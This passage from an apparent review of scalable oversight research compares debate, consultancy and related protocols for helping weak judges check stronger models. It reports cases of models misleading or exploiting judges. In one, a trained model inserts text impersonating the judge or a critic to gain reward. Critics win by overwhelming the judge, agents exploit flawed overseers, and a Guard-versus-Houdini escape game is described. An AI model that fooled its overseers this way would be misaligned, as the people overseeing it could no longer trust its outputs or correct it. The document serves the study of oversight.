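| Average probability given to the true answer | 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86 | 0.80 |
| ASD | 0 | 1.39 |

A team that wants the judge to be right as often as possible would pick consultancy, and a team that goes by the ASD would pick debate. Both measures can be calculated using an answer key, but the choice between them depends on how the protocol will be used. If it will only check the output of a finished model that is known to be honest, consultancy is better because the judge is more accurate (0.86 versus 0.80 for debate). If the verdicts will be used in training, the model will change in response to them and can't be counted on to keep arguing for what it believes, so the ASD matters more.

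Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried their measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models, some with a calculator, as the agents. Here they replaced the logarithms with squared errors, which avoids infinite scores. The formula then simplifies to 2(p_T − p_F) and ranges from −2 to 2. The four versions of debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42. The judge scored 1.24 with no help and 1.23 after reading a single argument. Consultancy, in which the judge could also question the system, scored only 0.28 to 0.37. The conversation seems to have given the consultant more chances to mislead the judge. The experiment was small and had only one judge, so debate's narrow lead over no help needs confirming.

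Even the choice between logarithms and squared errors can change which protocol wins. Suppose one protocol has p_T = 0.9 and p_F = 0.3, and another has 0.5 and 0.1. With logarithms the scores are 1.10 and 1.61, so the second protocol wins. With squared errors they are 1.2 and 0.8, so the first wins. Logarithmic scoring favors a protocol that makes lies very unlikely to succeed, even if the judge also doubts much of the truth.

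The ASD still requires ground truth, because the experimenter must know which answer is true to assign the sides. It also assumes that a model instructed to argue for a falsehood behaves like one that deceives without being told to. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues add that an average can hide a rare disaster, such as one piece of dangerous code getting past the judge, and suggest also looking at the worst scores. They acknowledge that a protocol might do well in such experiments only because the questions come from fields where ground truth exists.

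### Consultants that try to agree

A newer protocol replaces competition between the two models with collaboration. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, start with two consultants that have given different answers to a question. The consultants read each other's reasoning, identify the source of their disagreement, and decide whether to keep their own answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge then reads the exchange and gives a verdict.

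The questions came from the expert-level tests GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. The consultants were two pairs of models, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B. Jiang and colleagues kept the 620 cases in which the consultants disagreed and exactly one of them was right, which they could identify only with the answer key.

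| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Standard debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Stronger consultant alone | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points, but debate was a weak baseline here. One of the two consultants was always right, so choosing between their answers at random would have scored 50%. Double consultancy, in which the judge reads separate arguments from both consultants, is a better comparison. Recchia and colleagues note that it was also the strongest baseline in an earlier study of debate. Disagreement resolution beat double consultancy by 5.1 points overall, but with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 it scored 56.5%, compared with 59.3% for double consultancy.

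The judge contributed little to the new protocol's score. With either pair of consultants, the two agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. The score therefore depends almost entirely on which consultant gives way. Accepting every answer from the stronger consultant would have scored slightly higher. Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants follow their instructions and reason reliably, and they warn that the two may settle on a wrong answer together. If one consultant were deceptive and persuasive, a judge that accepts nearly every agreement would offer little protection.

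They also prove that disagreement resolution beats debate when the judge is weak enough and the consultants' stated confidence is accurate enough. The proof requires the mean squared error of that confidence to be below about 1/16 (0.0625). The lowest error in the experiment, for any model and any type of decision, was 0.068, so the case for disagreement resolution depends on the measured results rather than the proof.

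Some of those results are well supported. Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of test, judge and consultants. When Jiang and colleagues resampled the questions so that both consultants were right about equally often, it won in 11 of 12, so its lead was not due only to one consultant being stronger. But the lead depended on the judge. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as consultants, the weakest judges did 6.3 points better with disagreement resolution than with debate, while the two stronger groups of judges did 3.7 and 2.8 points worse.

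A team whose default is debate has good reason to add disagreement resolution to its candidates, especially if its judges are weak and it trusts its consultants to be honest. The evidence is too narrow to justify making it the default. All the questions came from multiple-choice exams, and the winner changed with the consultants even on a single test. On Humanity's Last Exam, double consultancy beat disagreement resolution by about 19 points with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, but lost by about 8 with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Before switching, the team should run both protocols on labelled questions from its own field, with its own models, and instruct one consultant to defend the wrong answer. That would show how often an honest consultant concedes to a dishonest one, which the published scores do not show.

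## A test for predicting when a critic will help the judge

Comparing every protocol on labelled questions for each new field and judge takes a lot of work. A quick test that predicted the best protocol would save most of that work, and designers could use it on frontier tasks if it needed no answer key. Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal propose a test of this kind in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. It covers only whether to show a weak judge a critic's opinion.

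### Five pairs of models

In proposer-critic debate, one copy of a strong model (the proposer) writes a solution. A second copy (the critic) reads it and decides whether to agree. Both then argue for their positions, and a weaker judge rules on whether the solution is right. Neither has to defend a view it thinks is wrong. The main baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic. In two shorter versions, the judge sees either only the solution or the solution with the critic's opening statement.

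The tasks were 976 competition programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A programming solution had to pass hidden tests. For each puzzle, the solver had to infer a rule from example grids and reproduce a hidden grid exactly. The judge saw everything the debaters saw. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues had found mixed results for debate under that condition.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debater solves | Judge solves | Gain from debate over consultancy |
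|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

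The gains are in macro-F1, which penalises a judge for accepting everything. For each class of solution, right and wrong, let h be the number the judge classifies correctly and e its total number of errors on both classes. The F1 score for the class is 2h/(2h + e), and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that accepts all 100 is 80% accurate, with F1 scores of 160/180 = 0.89 for the right solutions and 0 for the wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.44. A judge that accepts 70 of the right solutions and rejects 10 of the wrong ones is also 80% accurate, but its F1 scores are 140/160 = 0.88 and 20/40 = 0.50, so its macro-F1 is 0.69.

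Julian Michael, lead author of the 2023 study that introduced debates about a hidden story, objected that macro-F1 might favour debate. Judges accept more solutions after a consultancy, which can lower their macro-F1 even if judges in both protocols are guessing. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal replied in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the same experiments, with a calculation for the larger Qwen pair. Judges who guessed at random but accepted as many solutions as the real ones did would score 0.498 with debate and 0.487 with consultancy. That difference explains about one point of debate's 14-point lead. Debate also led in plain accuracy on the three successful pairings, by 7.6, 10.8 and 10.9 points, so a team would have chosen it on either measure.

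### What the critic changed

On those three pairings, the critic helped mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. Wrongful acceptances fell by 7 to 10 percentage points as a share of all verdicts, while wrongful rejections hardly changed. This matters if the verdicts will be used to train a model, because each wrongful acceptance rewards a bad answer. On the other two pairings, the experiment could easily have missed a gain smaller than about 3 to 5 points.

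More argument from the proposer's side did not make up for the lack of a critic. When Elasky and colleagues gave the judge a second, independent consultant on the programming problems, the larger Qwen judge showed no significant improvement and the smaller one got worse.

Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. On the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them 94% to 99% of the time. Without rebuttals, each task cost between a quarter and a half as much as a full debate. A team that only needs verdicts on finished answers could therefore ask for just one critique.

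Results from that setting may not carry over to training. Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization* imitates training by generating many solutions and favouring those that win the most debates. Adding a rebuttal round made the selected solutions more accurate on programming problems and on an older set of ARC puzzles, but less accurate on formal proofs. The main results cover only 28 questions.

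### The gain depends on the judge's prompt

The original prompt told the programming judge to work through an example itself, treat the proposer's defence as biased, produce a concrete failing input before calling a solution wrong, and lean towards "correct" when in doubt. Elasky and colleagues removed all four instructions and had the judge rule again on the same transcripts. They also tried both prompts with a larger judge, as strong as the debaters.

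| Judge and prompt | Bare solution | Consultancy | Debate | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 points (not significant) |

Debate scored about the same in all four rows, and its lead shrank because the baseline improved. The sceptical instructions had lowered the baseline's score by making the smaller judge reject many correct solutions, which accounted for about half of debate's original lead. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate. They did not repeat the puzzles with the simpler prompt, so the puzzle gains of 14.0 and 15.7 points could also be too high.

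The simpler prompt had the opposite effect on gpt-oss-20B, lowering its score by 2 to 7 points under every protocol. Formatting may explain part of the drop, since this judge returned many more unreadable verdicts without the longer instructions. A prompt tuned on one judge can therefore be the wrong choice for another. A fair comparison needs a prompt tuned separately for each judge and each protocol, including the baseline.

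### The two-part audit

The first part of the proposed audit tests whether the critic's decisions to agree or disagree separate right solutions from wrong ones better than the verdicts of a judge who sees only the solution. If they don't, the judge has nothing to gain from the critic. The second part tests whether the judge checks the critic's claims or just repeats them. The critics' scores below are calculated from the published counts of their decisions.

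| Judge | Judge alone | Critic | Critic's advantage | Judge with critic's opening | Correct verdicts that involved checking, critic present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.856 | 19.5 points | 0.846 | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.898 | 17.9 points | 0.896 | 91–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.741 | 12.0 points | 0.761 | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.731 | −5.8 points | 0.773 | 16–31% |
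| Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.735 | 0.6 points | 0.752 | 25–53% |

Both parts separate the three successes from the two failures. All five critics were better at checking solutions than at finding them, as models often are, so this more obvious measure does not separate the two groups. For example, gpt-oss-120B solved 67.7% of the programming problems and classified 79.8% of the solutions correctly. Its judge, working alone, classified 83.3% correctly, so the critic had nothing to add.

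A model can also easily pass the test of checking solutions more accurately than it solves problems. The proposer and critic are the same model, so a critic that agreed with every solution would be right exactly as often as the model solves the problem. A positive difference between checking and solving accuracy therefore shows only that the critic does better than it would by always agreeing.

In one programming problem, the judge successfully checked the critic's claim. The program had to decide whether a tree with n nodes could have a given total of subtree sizes. It took the smallest possible total to be n, but the true minimum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs, filled in a table of ticks and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge rederived it, tried a tree with three nodes and a total of 3, saw that the total must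 be at least 5, and rejected the program.

In a case involving gpt-oss, the program failed only when n was 0, and the critic pointed to that input. The judge wrote a table in which the program handled n = 0 as a special case, though the program contained no such case, and dismissed the objection with 99% confidence.

### Checking or copying

A judge that always copied the critic's decision would improve on its solo score by exactly the critic's advantage. In the three successful pairings, the judge's score with the critic's opening was within about two points of the critic's own score. The first part of the audit may therefore predict the gain so well because these judges mostly adopted the critic's decisions.

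A judge can work through an example and still adopt the critic's answer, so the high checking rates don't necessarily contradict this. Elasky and colleagues later found that, for the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it classifies correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. They concluded that much of debate's benefit probably came from the critic's ability and that the judge was "likely just rubber stamping". Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, so some of the drop would have happened even without rubber stamping.

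A judge becomes more accurate by following a better-informed critic, as a person does by deferring to a good model, but this offers little protection if the critic wants a wrong solution to pass. The critics here were trying to be right, and Michael described the set-up as closer to an elaborate grader than to adversarial debate. Using several judges may not help either. Carro and colleagues had panels of three to seven AI judges discuss debates and found no significant improvement in group accuracy. In panels of copies of one model, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer adopted the right one. The opposite happened in panels that mixed different models.

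### How much five pairings can show

A measure unrelated to debate would have a one in ten chance of ranking the three successes above the two failures. Elasky and colleagues also considered the judge's solving ability and the difference between checking and solving, so they had several chances to find a measure that fitted. They call their chosen measure a hypothesis that the five pairings support, and acknowledge that it is hard to separate from general capability. The successes involved their most capable pairings, so a rule to use debate only with strong recent models would have sorted the five equally well. The judge and critic in each pairing also came from the same model family, so they may share blind spots.

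The two parts of the audit passed or failed together, so the experiment does not show whether both are necessary. The result of the first part also depends on the judge's prompt. With the simpler prompt, the larger Qwen critic's advantage falls from 19.5 to 11.0 points, although the critic's decisions are the same.

When Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems, the critic in the gpt-oss pair seemed to help only because it undid the harm from the proposer's speeches. The judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, 0.682 in full consultancy and 0.746 in debate. For the larger Qwen pair, the critic's opening raised the judge's score from 0.641 to 0.709 in mathematics, compared with 0.661 to 0.846 in programming. A team that had audited this pair on programming would have correctly expected a gain in mathematics, but one more than twice as large as the actual gain.

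### Running the audit without true answers

The first version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends labeling a small sample of the target task, measuring the critic's advantage, and then reading some short debates to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Only the last step is possible on a frontier task, and it is harder than it looks.

The published checking rates cover only correct verdicts, so Elasky and colleagues needed the answers to select the transcripts. A single model, Claude Opus, then labelled them, and no human checked its labels. A team without answers could measure checking across all verdicts, but a poor judge could then look careful. In at least 89% of wrongful acceptances on the puzzles, the judge had accepted the proposer's rule and tested the solution only against that rule. Wrongful rejections also usually came with a detailed argument. In one,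 the judge invented a bug that the preceding line of the program ruled out. A reader can see that a judge has attempted a check, but deciding whether the check is sound takes some of the expertise that is missing on a frontier task.

A team without labels can count the verdicts the critic changes instead of measuring the critic's advantage. Accuracy can't change by more than the share of verdicts that change. This count would have justified dropping rebuttals for Gemini, where they changed only 0.8% of the judge's verdicts. If a critic changes 30% of the verdicts, the limit is too loose to be useful.

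If experts can label a few solutions, they should again start with those on which the critic disagrees with the judge working alone. As with other F1 comparisons, these labels may not be enough to determine which of the two has the higher macro-F1.

Expert labels can mislead when the experts disagree. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) compared AI judges with human raters on code summaries and descriptions of code changes. When the raters disagreed about an item, combining their ratings into one label often made the AI judges appear to match or outperform people. An auditor who used such labels could wrongly conclude that a critic has an advantage.

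A stronger model could supply the labels instead. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) warns that the share of answers an imperfect AI judge marks as correct is generally a biased estimate of true accuracy. The bias is worse for this audit if the labelling model tends to make the same mistakes as the critic. Suppose that, out of 100 solutions, the critic classifies 80 correctly and the judge 83, roughly as in the gpt-oss pairing. The labelling model classifies 90 correctly, and its ten mistakes are all on solutions that the critic also gets wrong and the judge gets right. Measured against its labels, the critic scores 90 and the judge 73. The critic appears to be 17 points better than the judge when it is actually three points worse, so the team adopts a protocol that is likely to do harm.

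Agreement among several AI judges is no safer as a substitute. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) had six models grade how AI agents used software tools. The models agreed 79.1% of the time when they saw the true answers and 92.6% when they did not. The prompt caused the higher agreement by pushing their verdicts towards the same few values.

That leaves measuring the critic's advantage on a proxy task, which works only if the proxy's answer key is sound. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons and better in one. In one set of programming debates between two proposers, judges accepted 90% of wrong solutions, compared with 30% when they saw no arguments. At the time, Elasky and Nakasako thought the judges were too easily convinced. The later paper attributes the results to faulty specifications and tests in the benchmark, BigCodeBench,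 where AI reviewers flagged problems in 646 of 1,140 tasks. One specification asked for a series of dates including both endpoints, so 1 to 10 January should have given ten dates, but the test accepted only nine. A judge who correctly approved a solution with ten dates would have been counted as fooled. If the later explanation is right, errors in the answer key made debate rank below consultancy.

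### When the verdicts train the model

The audit describes fixed models, and training changes them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, in most cases by inserting text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic trained alongside it, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then stayed high. The model was at first slightly worse than the judge at solving the problems, so an audit before training might have shown no useful advantage and ruled out debate.

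The two parts of the audit also gave different results in this experiment. Kenton and colleagues used true labels to train a critic, which learned to classify solutions accurately, but a critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict improved slowly. The critics in the main experiment also needed a word limit, because without one they won almost every debate by overwhelming the judge with long critiques. A critic's advantage and a judge's willingness to check can both change during training, so a team would have to repeat the audit as training goes on, with true labels each time.

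## Games in which the strength of the overseen system can be set

The model that Kenton and colleagues trained grew stronger than its judge during the experiment, and the critic became more useful as the model improved. A team choosing a protocol for a future system would like to raise the system's strength beforehand and see which protocol works best at each level. Nobody can freely set the strength of a language model, but a team can set the strength of a player in a game small enough for a computer to play perfectly.

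### An image seen through four cells

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, tried such a game on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They trained a small classifier to recognise a digit from four random pixels, and it was right 48.2% of the time. Two players who could see the whole digit then took turns revealing pixels to it, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest player won on 85.2% of the images, even though the liar could use whichever false digit worked best. Irving and colleagues compared debate only with random pixels, so they could not tell whether a single adviser would have done as well.

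A version from August 2026 adds that comparison. The judge is a small neural network that sees four of an image's 36 cells and assigns the image to one of ten classes. In consultancy, one agent names a class and reveals the four cells that make the judge most confident in it. In debate, the first agent names a class and reveals two cells, and an opponent reveals two others to make that class look unlikely. In a longer debate, the agents take turns revealing one cell at a time. Both agents choose the moves that work best on this judge, regardless of which class is correct.

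The experimenters used the image sets MNIST, FashionMNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They also made a "whitened" copy of each, removing the differences between classes that a simple linear classifier could exploit.

Each protocol received two scores. Selection accuracy is how often the first agent names the true class. Judge accuracy is how often the judge's own top choice is the true class after the judge has seen the cells. If the agent correctly names a 7 but the opponent's cells persuade the judge that it is a 1, the game counts as correct for selection accuracy but not for judge accuracy. Selection accuracy matters more when the verdicts are used for training, because the trained system will later answer without a judge.

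### Quantilization

A perfect search produces only the strongest possible agent. To get weaker ones, the experimenters used quantilization, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed as a safer way to build AI agents. A quantilizer ranks the available actions, keeps the top fraction q and picks one at random. There are 58,905 ways to choose four cells out of 36, so with q at 0.1 the consultant draws from the about 5,890 that the judge finds most convincing. With q at 1 it draws from all of them, and at full strength it always picks the most convincing one.

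This limits how much harm the agent can do. An action in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely as it would be in a draw from all the actions. If one choice of cells in 10,000 badly fools the judge, an agent with q at 0.1 will make such a choice in at most one game in 1,000 on average. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, states that in general a 0.1-quantilizer does at most ten times as much harm on average as a random draw, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times as much. At full strength, the bound in the image game is 58,905 times the harm of a random draw, so it offers almost no protection.

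The agent's choice of cells is random, but its choice of class is not: it names the class that does best on average over the cells it might reveal. At the weakest setting, it averages the judge's opinion over every possible choice of cells, which is much more accurate than relying on a single opinion. On MNIST, the agent names the true digit 93.5% of the time this way, while the judge recognises only 60.6% of digits from four random cells. Consultancy and debate both start from this average, so they are equally accurate at the weakest setting.

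### Three experiments and three choices

The table gives selection accuracy on two of the six datasets, with two cells from each side in debate. The ranges in the last row cover three scoring rules for the opponent.

| | MNIST: consultancy | MNIST: debate | Whitened FashionMNIST: consultancy | Whitened FashionMNIST: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed judge, weakest agents | 93.5% | 93.5% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
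| Fixed judge, strongest agents | 90.4% | 95.3% | 50.6% | 73.3% |
| Judge trained on the protocol | 94.4% | 93.4–94.1% | 75.5% | 75.4–76.2% |

A team that tuned with a fixed judge and weak agents would see no difference between debate and consultancy, and would pick consultancy because it needs only one agent. With strong agents, it would pick debate. From the weakest setting to the strongest, consultancy fell by 3.1 to 22.8 points depending on the dataset, while debate's change ranged from a 4.0-point drop to a 1.8-point gain. With the strongest agents, debate led on all six datasets, by 4.8 to 22.9 points. With a judge trained on the protocol, that lead disappeared, so the team would have no reason to use a second agent.

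A team that picks debate when consultancy would have done as well wastes some computing, but one that picks consultancy for a strong agent and a fixed judge can lose more than 20 points. If a team can't train its judge and doesn't know how strong the system will become, the results of this game favour debate.

Debate held up because the opponent kept the first agent away from the rare combinations of cells that fool the judge. It added little else, and with equally strong players it never improved on its starting point by more than 2.9 points, although the best four cells would have let the judge reach 99.2% on MNIST.

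Judge accuracy would have been a poor guide to the effect of strengthening the consultant. On whitened MNIST, it rose from 58.0% at the weakest setting to a peak of 79.5%, then fell to 72.0%. Selection accuracy fell from 94.7% to 72.0% over the same range. On five of the six datasets, judge accuracy peaked between 78% and 95% of the way to full strength. A team that stopped testing before the peak would have thought that stronger consultants were safe, and a curve of oversight success against capability fitted to its results would have missed the fall. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns of this danger with quantilizers, where increasing their strength seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

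A team without labels could still have noticed that the consultant's answers were changing, but not whether the changes were for the better.

### Training the judge takes true labels

In the third experiment, the experimenters adjusted the judge towards the image's true class after every game, which is impossible on a frontier task. Irving and colleagues kept their judge fixed for this reason. They wrote that joint training "would be particularly bad as a test of debate". The case for training the judge is that the theory behind debate assumes a judge limited only by its computing power. A fixed judge also has habits that a strong agent can exploit, so debate may do better just because it blocks those exploits.

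However, the experiment also used weaker agents than the strongest ones that had faced the fixed judge, which could explain some of the lost lead. Running every possible game at each training step would have taken too long, so the agents chose from 1,296 sampled games per image. But a follow-up on whitened FashionMNIST suggests that training the judge did matter. When the consultant searched 1,296 choices of cells instead of 324, with a separate judge trained for each search size, its accuracy rose from 73.6% to 76.6%. Greater strength had made the consultant less accurate against the fixed judge.

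Training the judge also changed the best number of turns. With the fixed judge and the strongest agents, alternating single cells gave almost the same selection accuracy as revealing two at a time. With trained judges that could see the named class, alternating lowered that accuracy by about 5 points on MNIST and 9 on whitened FashionMNIST. The experimenters found no clear explanation, though the alternating players considered only six cells at each turn, which may have limited their play.

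Under one scoring rule, the opponent also names a class before any cells are revealed, and it may name the same one as the first agent. If it does, neither can gain anything, so they have no reason to reveal useful cells. When the judge could not see the named classes, its accuracy on MNIST fell to about 58%, while the first agent still named the right digit 93.8% of the time with two cells from each side. A team would therefore have discarded the protocol if it measured the judge's accuracy but kept it if it measured the first agent's. The experimenters fixed the problem by having the opponent name its class last.

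A developer that trains a judge on a proxy task and then uses it unchanged at the frontier needs to know whether the judge's resistance to manipulation carries over. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes training a judge and debaters together on questions about hidden stories, using the correct answers to train the judge. On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge, trained on the answers without seeing any arguments, stayed at about 67%, so the first had probably become better at evaluating arguments. As a next step, the update proposes freezing the judge, training debaters on a different task with known answers, and checking whether the verdicts are still reliable. The new debaters might find weaknesses in the judge that the original training never exposed.

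### Fixed judges with language models

The results of training experiments with language models also depend on the judge. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes models that learned to solve mathematics problems by winning debates before a fixed judge. Training with debate produced more accurate solutions than training with consultancy when the judge was the small model Llama 3.1 8B, but there was no clear difference when the judge was as strong as the debaters. The comparison used a single random seed, and the researchers had worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts.

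Selection accuracy and judge accuracy also diverged. In the longer version of debate, the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the weak judge rejected more and more correct solutions. But the solutions kept improving. A team that tracked only the judge's accuracy might have abandoned a protocol that was still training the solver well.

Kenton and colleagues' training experiment suggests that the best number of rounds also depends on the judge. With their standard judge, letting the solver answer the critic did not help in preliminary runs. They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than fifty words. With this weaker judge, the extra round made the verdicts more reliable and the solutions more accurate, and the results almost matched those of the standard judge without the extra round. A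 team that dropped the round after testing with a good judge could therefore need it once the capability gap widened.

### Overseers with built-in flaws

Experimenters can also set the overseer's weaknesses. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) does this with a simplified version of the game Codenames. A language model sees six good words and four bad ones and gives a one-word clue. A fixed program guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops at the first bad word. The true score is the number of good words the program guesses.

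The overseer is a program that estimates this score, and the model trains on its estimates. The researchers gave it three flaws. A lazy overseer ignores two of the good words, a negligent one ignores two of the bad words, and a biased one underestimates how similar two of the bad words are to the clue.

They tested three protocols. In the direct protocol, the overseer scores the clue alone. In consultancy, the model lists the words it is aiming at, so the overseer doesn't have to look through the good words and laziness does no harm. In the critique protocol, a second model also points out bad words that the program might guess before one of the targets. The overseer only has to check these objections, so negligence does no harm either. Neither form of help corrects bias, because the biased overseer still gets the final comparison wrong.

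To make the test harder, the researchers gave the model an extra reward for clues that the flawed overseer rated higher than a sound one would. The table shows the true scores with this reward at its main setting.

| Overseer | Direct | Consultancy | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw | **3.29** | 3.11 | 2.87 |
| Lazy | 2.71 | **3.11** | 2.87 |
| Negligent | 1.73 | 2.35 | **2.87** |
| Biased | 1.46 | 2.38 | **2.40** |

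The best protocol depends on the overseer's flaw. A team that tuned with a sound overseer would pick the direct protocol. If its real overseer were negligent, the score would then be 1.73, instead of 2.87 with critiques. The team would not see this loss in the negligent overseer's ratings, which averaged 4.00 for clues from the direct protocol.

Critiques took more computing to train but required less work from the overseer. The two assisted protocols, consultancy and critiques, each ran for 672 training steps, compared with 336 for the direct protocol, and each critique step took about twice as much computing as a consultancy step because it trained two models. A sound overseer made 8.96 word comparisons per clue under the direct protocol, 4.52 under consultancy and 2.25 under critiques.

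### Choosing when the flaw is unknown

A team that doesn't know its overseer's real flaws can simulate several plausible ones and pick the protocol that performs best across them. One way to choose is to compare each protocol's worst score. With the incentive, these are 1.46 for the direct protocol, 2.35 for consultancy and 2.40 for critiques. If all four overseers are equally likely, the averages are 2.30, 2.74 and 2.75. Each score comes from a single training run, so the small lead of critiques over consultancy is weak evidence that critiques are better, but the case for using either of them instead of the direct protocol is much stronger.

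The incentive to fool the overseer matters as much as the list of flaws. Without it, the worst scores are 2.69, 2.70 and 2.60 in the same order, and the averages are 2.96, 2.92 and 2.86. A team that tested only a model without the incentive would have no reason to use assistance. A robustness test should therefore include a model that tries to exploit the flaws.

The worst-case rule stops being useful if the list includes a flaw that no protocol can correct. The researchers also replaced the language model with a search that sampled possible clues and kept the one with the highest reward. With the incentive and a biased overseer, the search scored 1.16, 1.13 and 1.16 under the three protocols. The protocols are therefore practically equal when judged by their worst scores, although critiques score far higher than consultancy with a negligent overseer (3.07 compared with 1.09). The team would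 have to weigh the flaws by how likely they are, which requires evidence about real overseers. The confirmation bias that Recchia and colleagues observed is an obvious candidate for the list, but nobody has written it as a simple program and tested protocols against it in this game.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* suggests a way to avoid listing flaws. It assumes that human judges are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, without saying which ones. The debater who attacks a claim may choose that share of questions and change the judges' answers to them. In theory, if both debaters have unlimited ability, the claim survives only if some argument for it can withstand any errors on that share of questions. However, a 1% error rate on ordinary questions offers little protection if the debaters can steer the debate towards the 1% that people get wrong.

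Setting ε is another tuning problem. In reply to a reader's question, the post suggests raising it until the protocol is too strict for useful work to progress, then lowering it slightly. This shows how high ε can be while still allowing useful work, but not whether people's real error rate is below it. The post also suggests estimating the error rate by giving larger teams of experts more time, which works only if those teams can find the answer.

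### From games to language models

In the image game, one protocol's lead appeared as the agents grew stronger and disappeared when the judge was trained. This counterexample refutes the general claim that rankings found with weak systems will hold for strong ones. It doesn't show how strong a language model must be before the ranking changes, or whether the ranking will change in the same direction.

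Some of the results depend on features of images. Random cells are informative, which is why the weakest agents did so well, but random lines from a book would rarely answer a question about it. The agents also can't fake a cell, but a language model can invent a quotation. In Codenames, the researchers wrote the flaws and protocols themselves, so the finding that critiques make up for negligence follows from the code. A sound overseer in Codenames can also settle any objection with one comparison. The mathematics critics won with false objections because their judge could not do this.

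A team can roughly set a language model's strength by generating many arguments and keeping the most persuasive, as Arcadia Alignment did to imitate training. Arcadia Alignment regards success in such a test as necessary but not sufficient for success in training, because training can also produce behaviour that the original model would almost never have shown.

Games are also an inexpensive way to test rules for choosing a protocol. A team could choose a protocol after seeing only the results for weak agents, then score that choice with agents at full strength. In the image game with a fixed judge, choosing the cheaper protocol when the weakest agents did equally well under both would have failed on all six datasets. A rule based on falling selection accuracy might have succeeded, because accuracy under consultancy declined almost steadily as the agents grew stronger. But measuring both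 the trend and the final score requires true labels, which the team would not have on a frontier task.

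## Fitted capability curves and the best number of oversight steps

A team that has win rates at several levels of capability can fit a curve to them and extend it to systems not yet built. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this in which language models of different strengths play oversight games against one another. The researchers convert the win rates into ratings, fit each role's rating against general capability, and compute how many oversight steps give the best chance of success.

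### From win rates to fitted curves

In each game, an overseer (the "Guard") tries to stop an adversary ("Houdini") from getting past it, and the models play both roles. Engels and colleagues summarise the results with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. If the overseer's rating is G and the adversary's is H, the overseer wins with probability

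p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Every model has two ratings in each game, one as overseer and one as adversary, fitted together to match the measured win rates as closely as possible. An overseer has a 50% chance of winning when its rating equals the adversary's, 76% when it leads by 200 points, and 91% when it leads by 400.

These domain ratings measure skill at one role in one game. As a measure of general capability, Engels and colleagues use ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. They expect the domain rating to depend on the general rating g in three stages:

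- E₁ when g is at most g₁
- E₁ + m(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂
- E₂ when g is at least g₂

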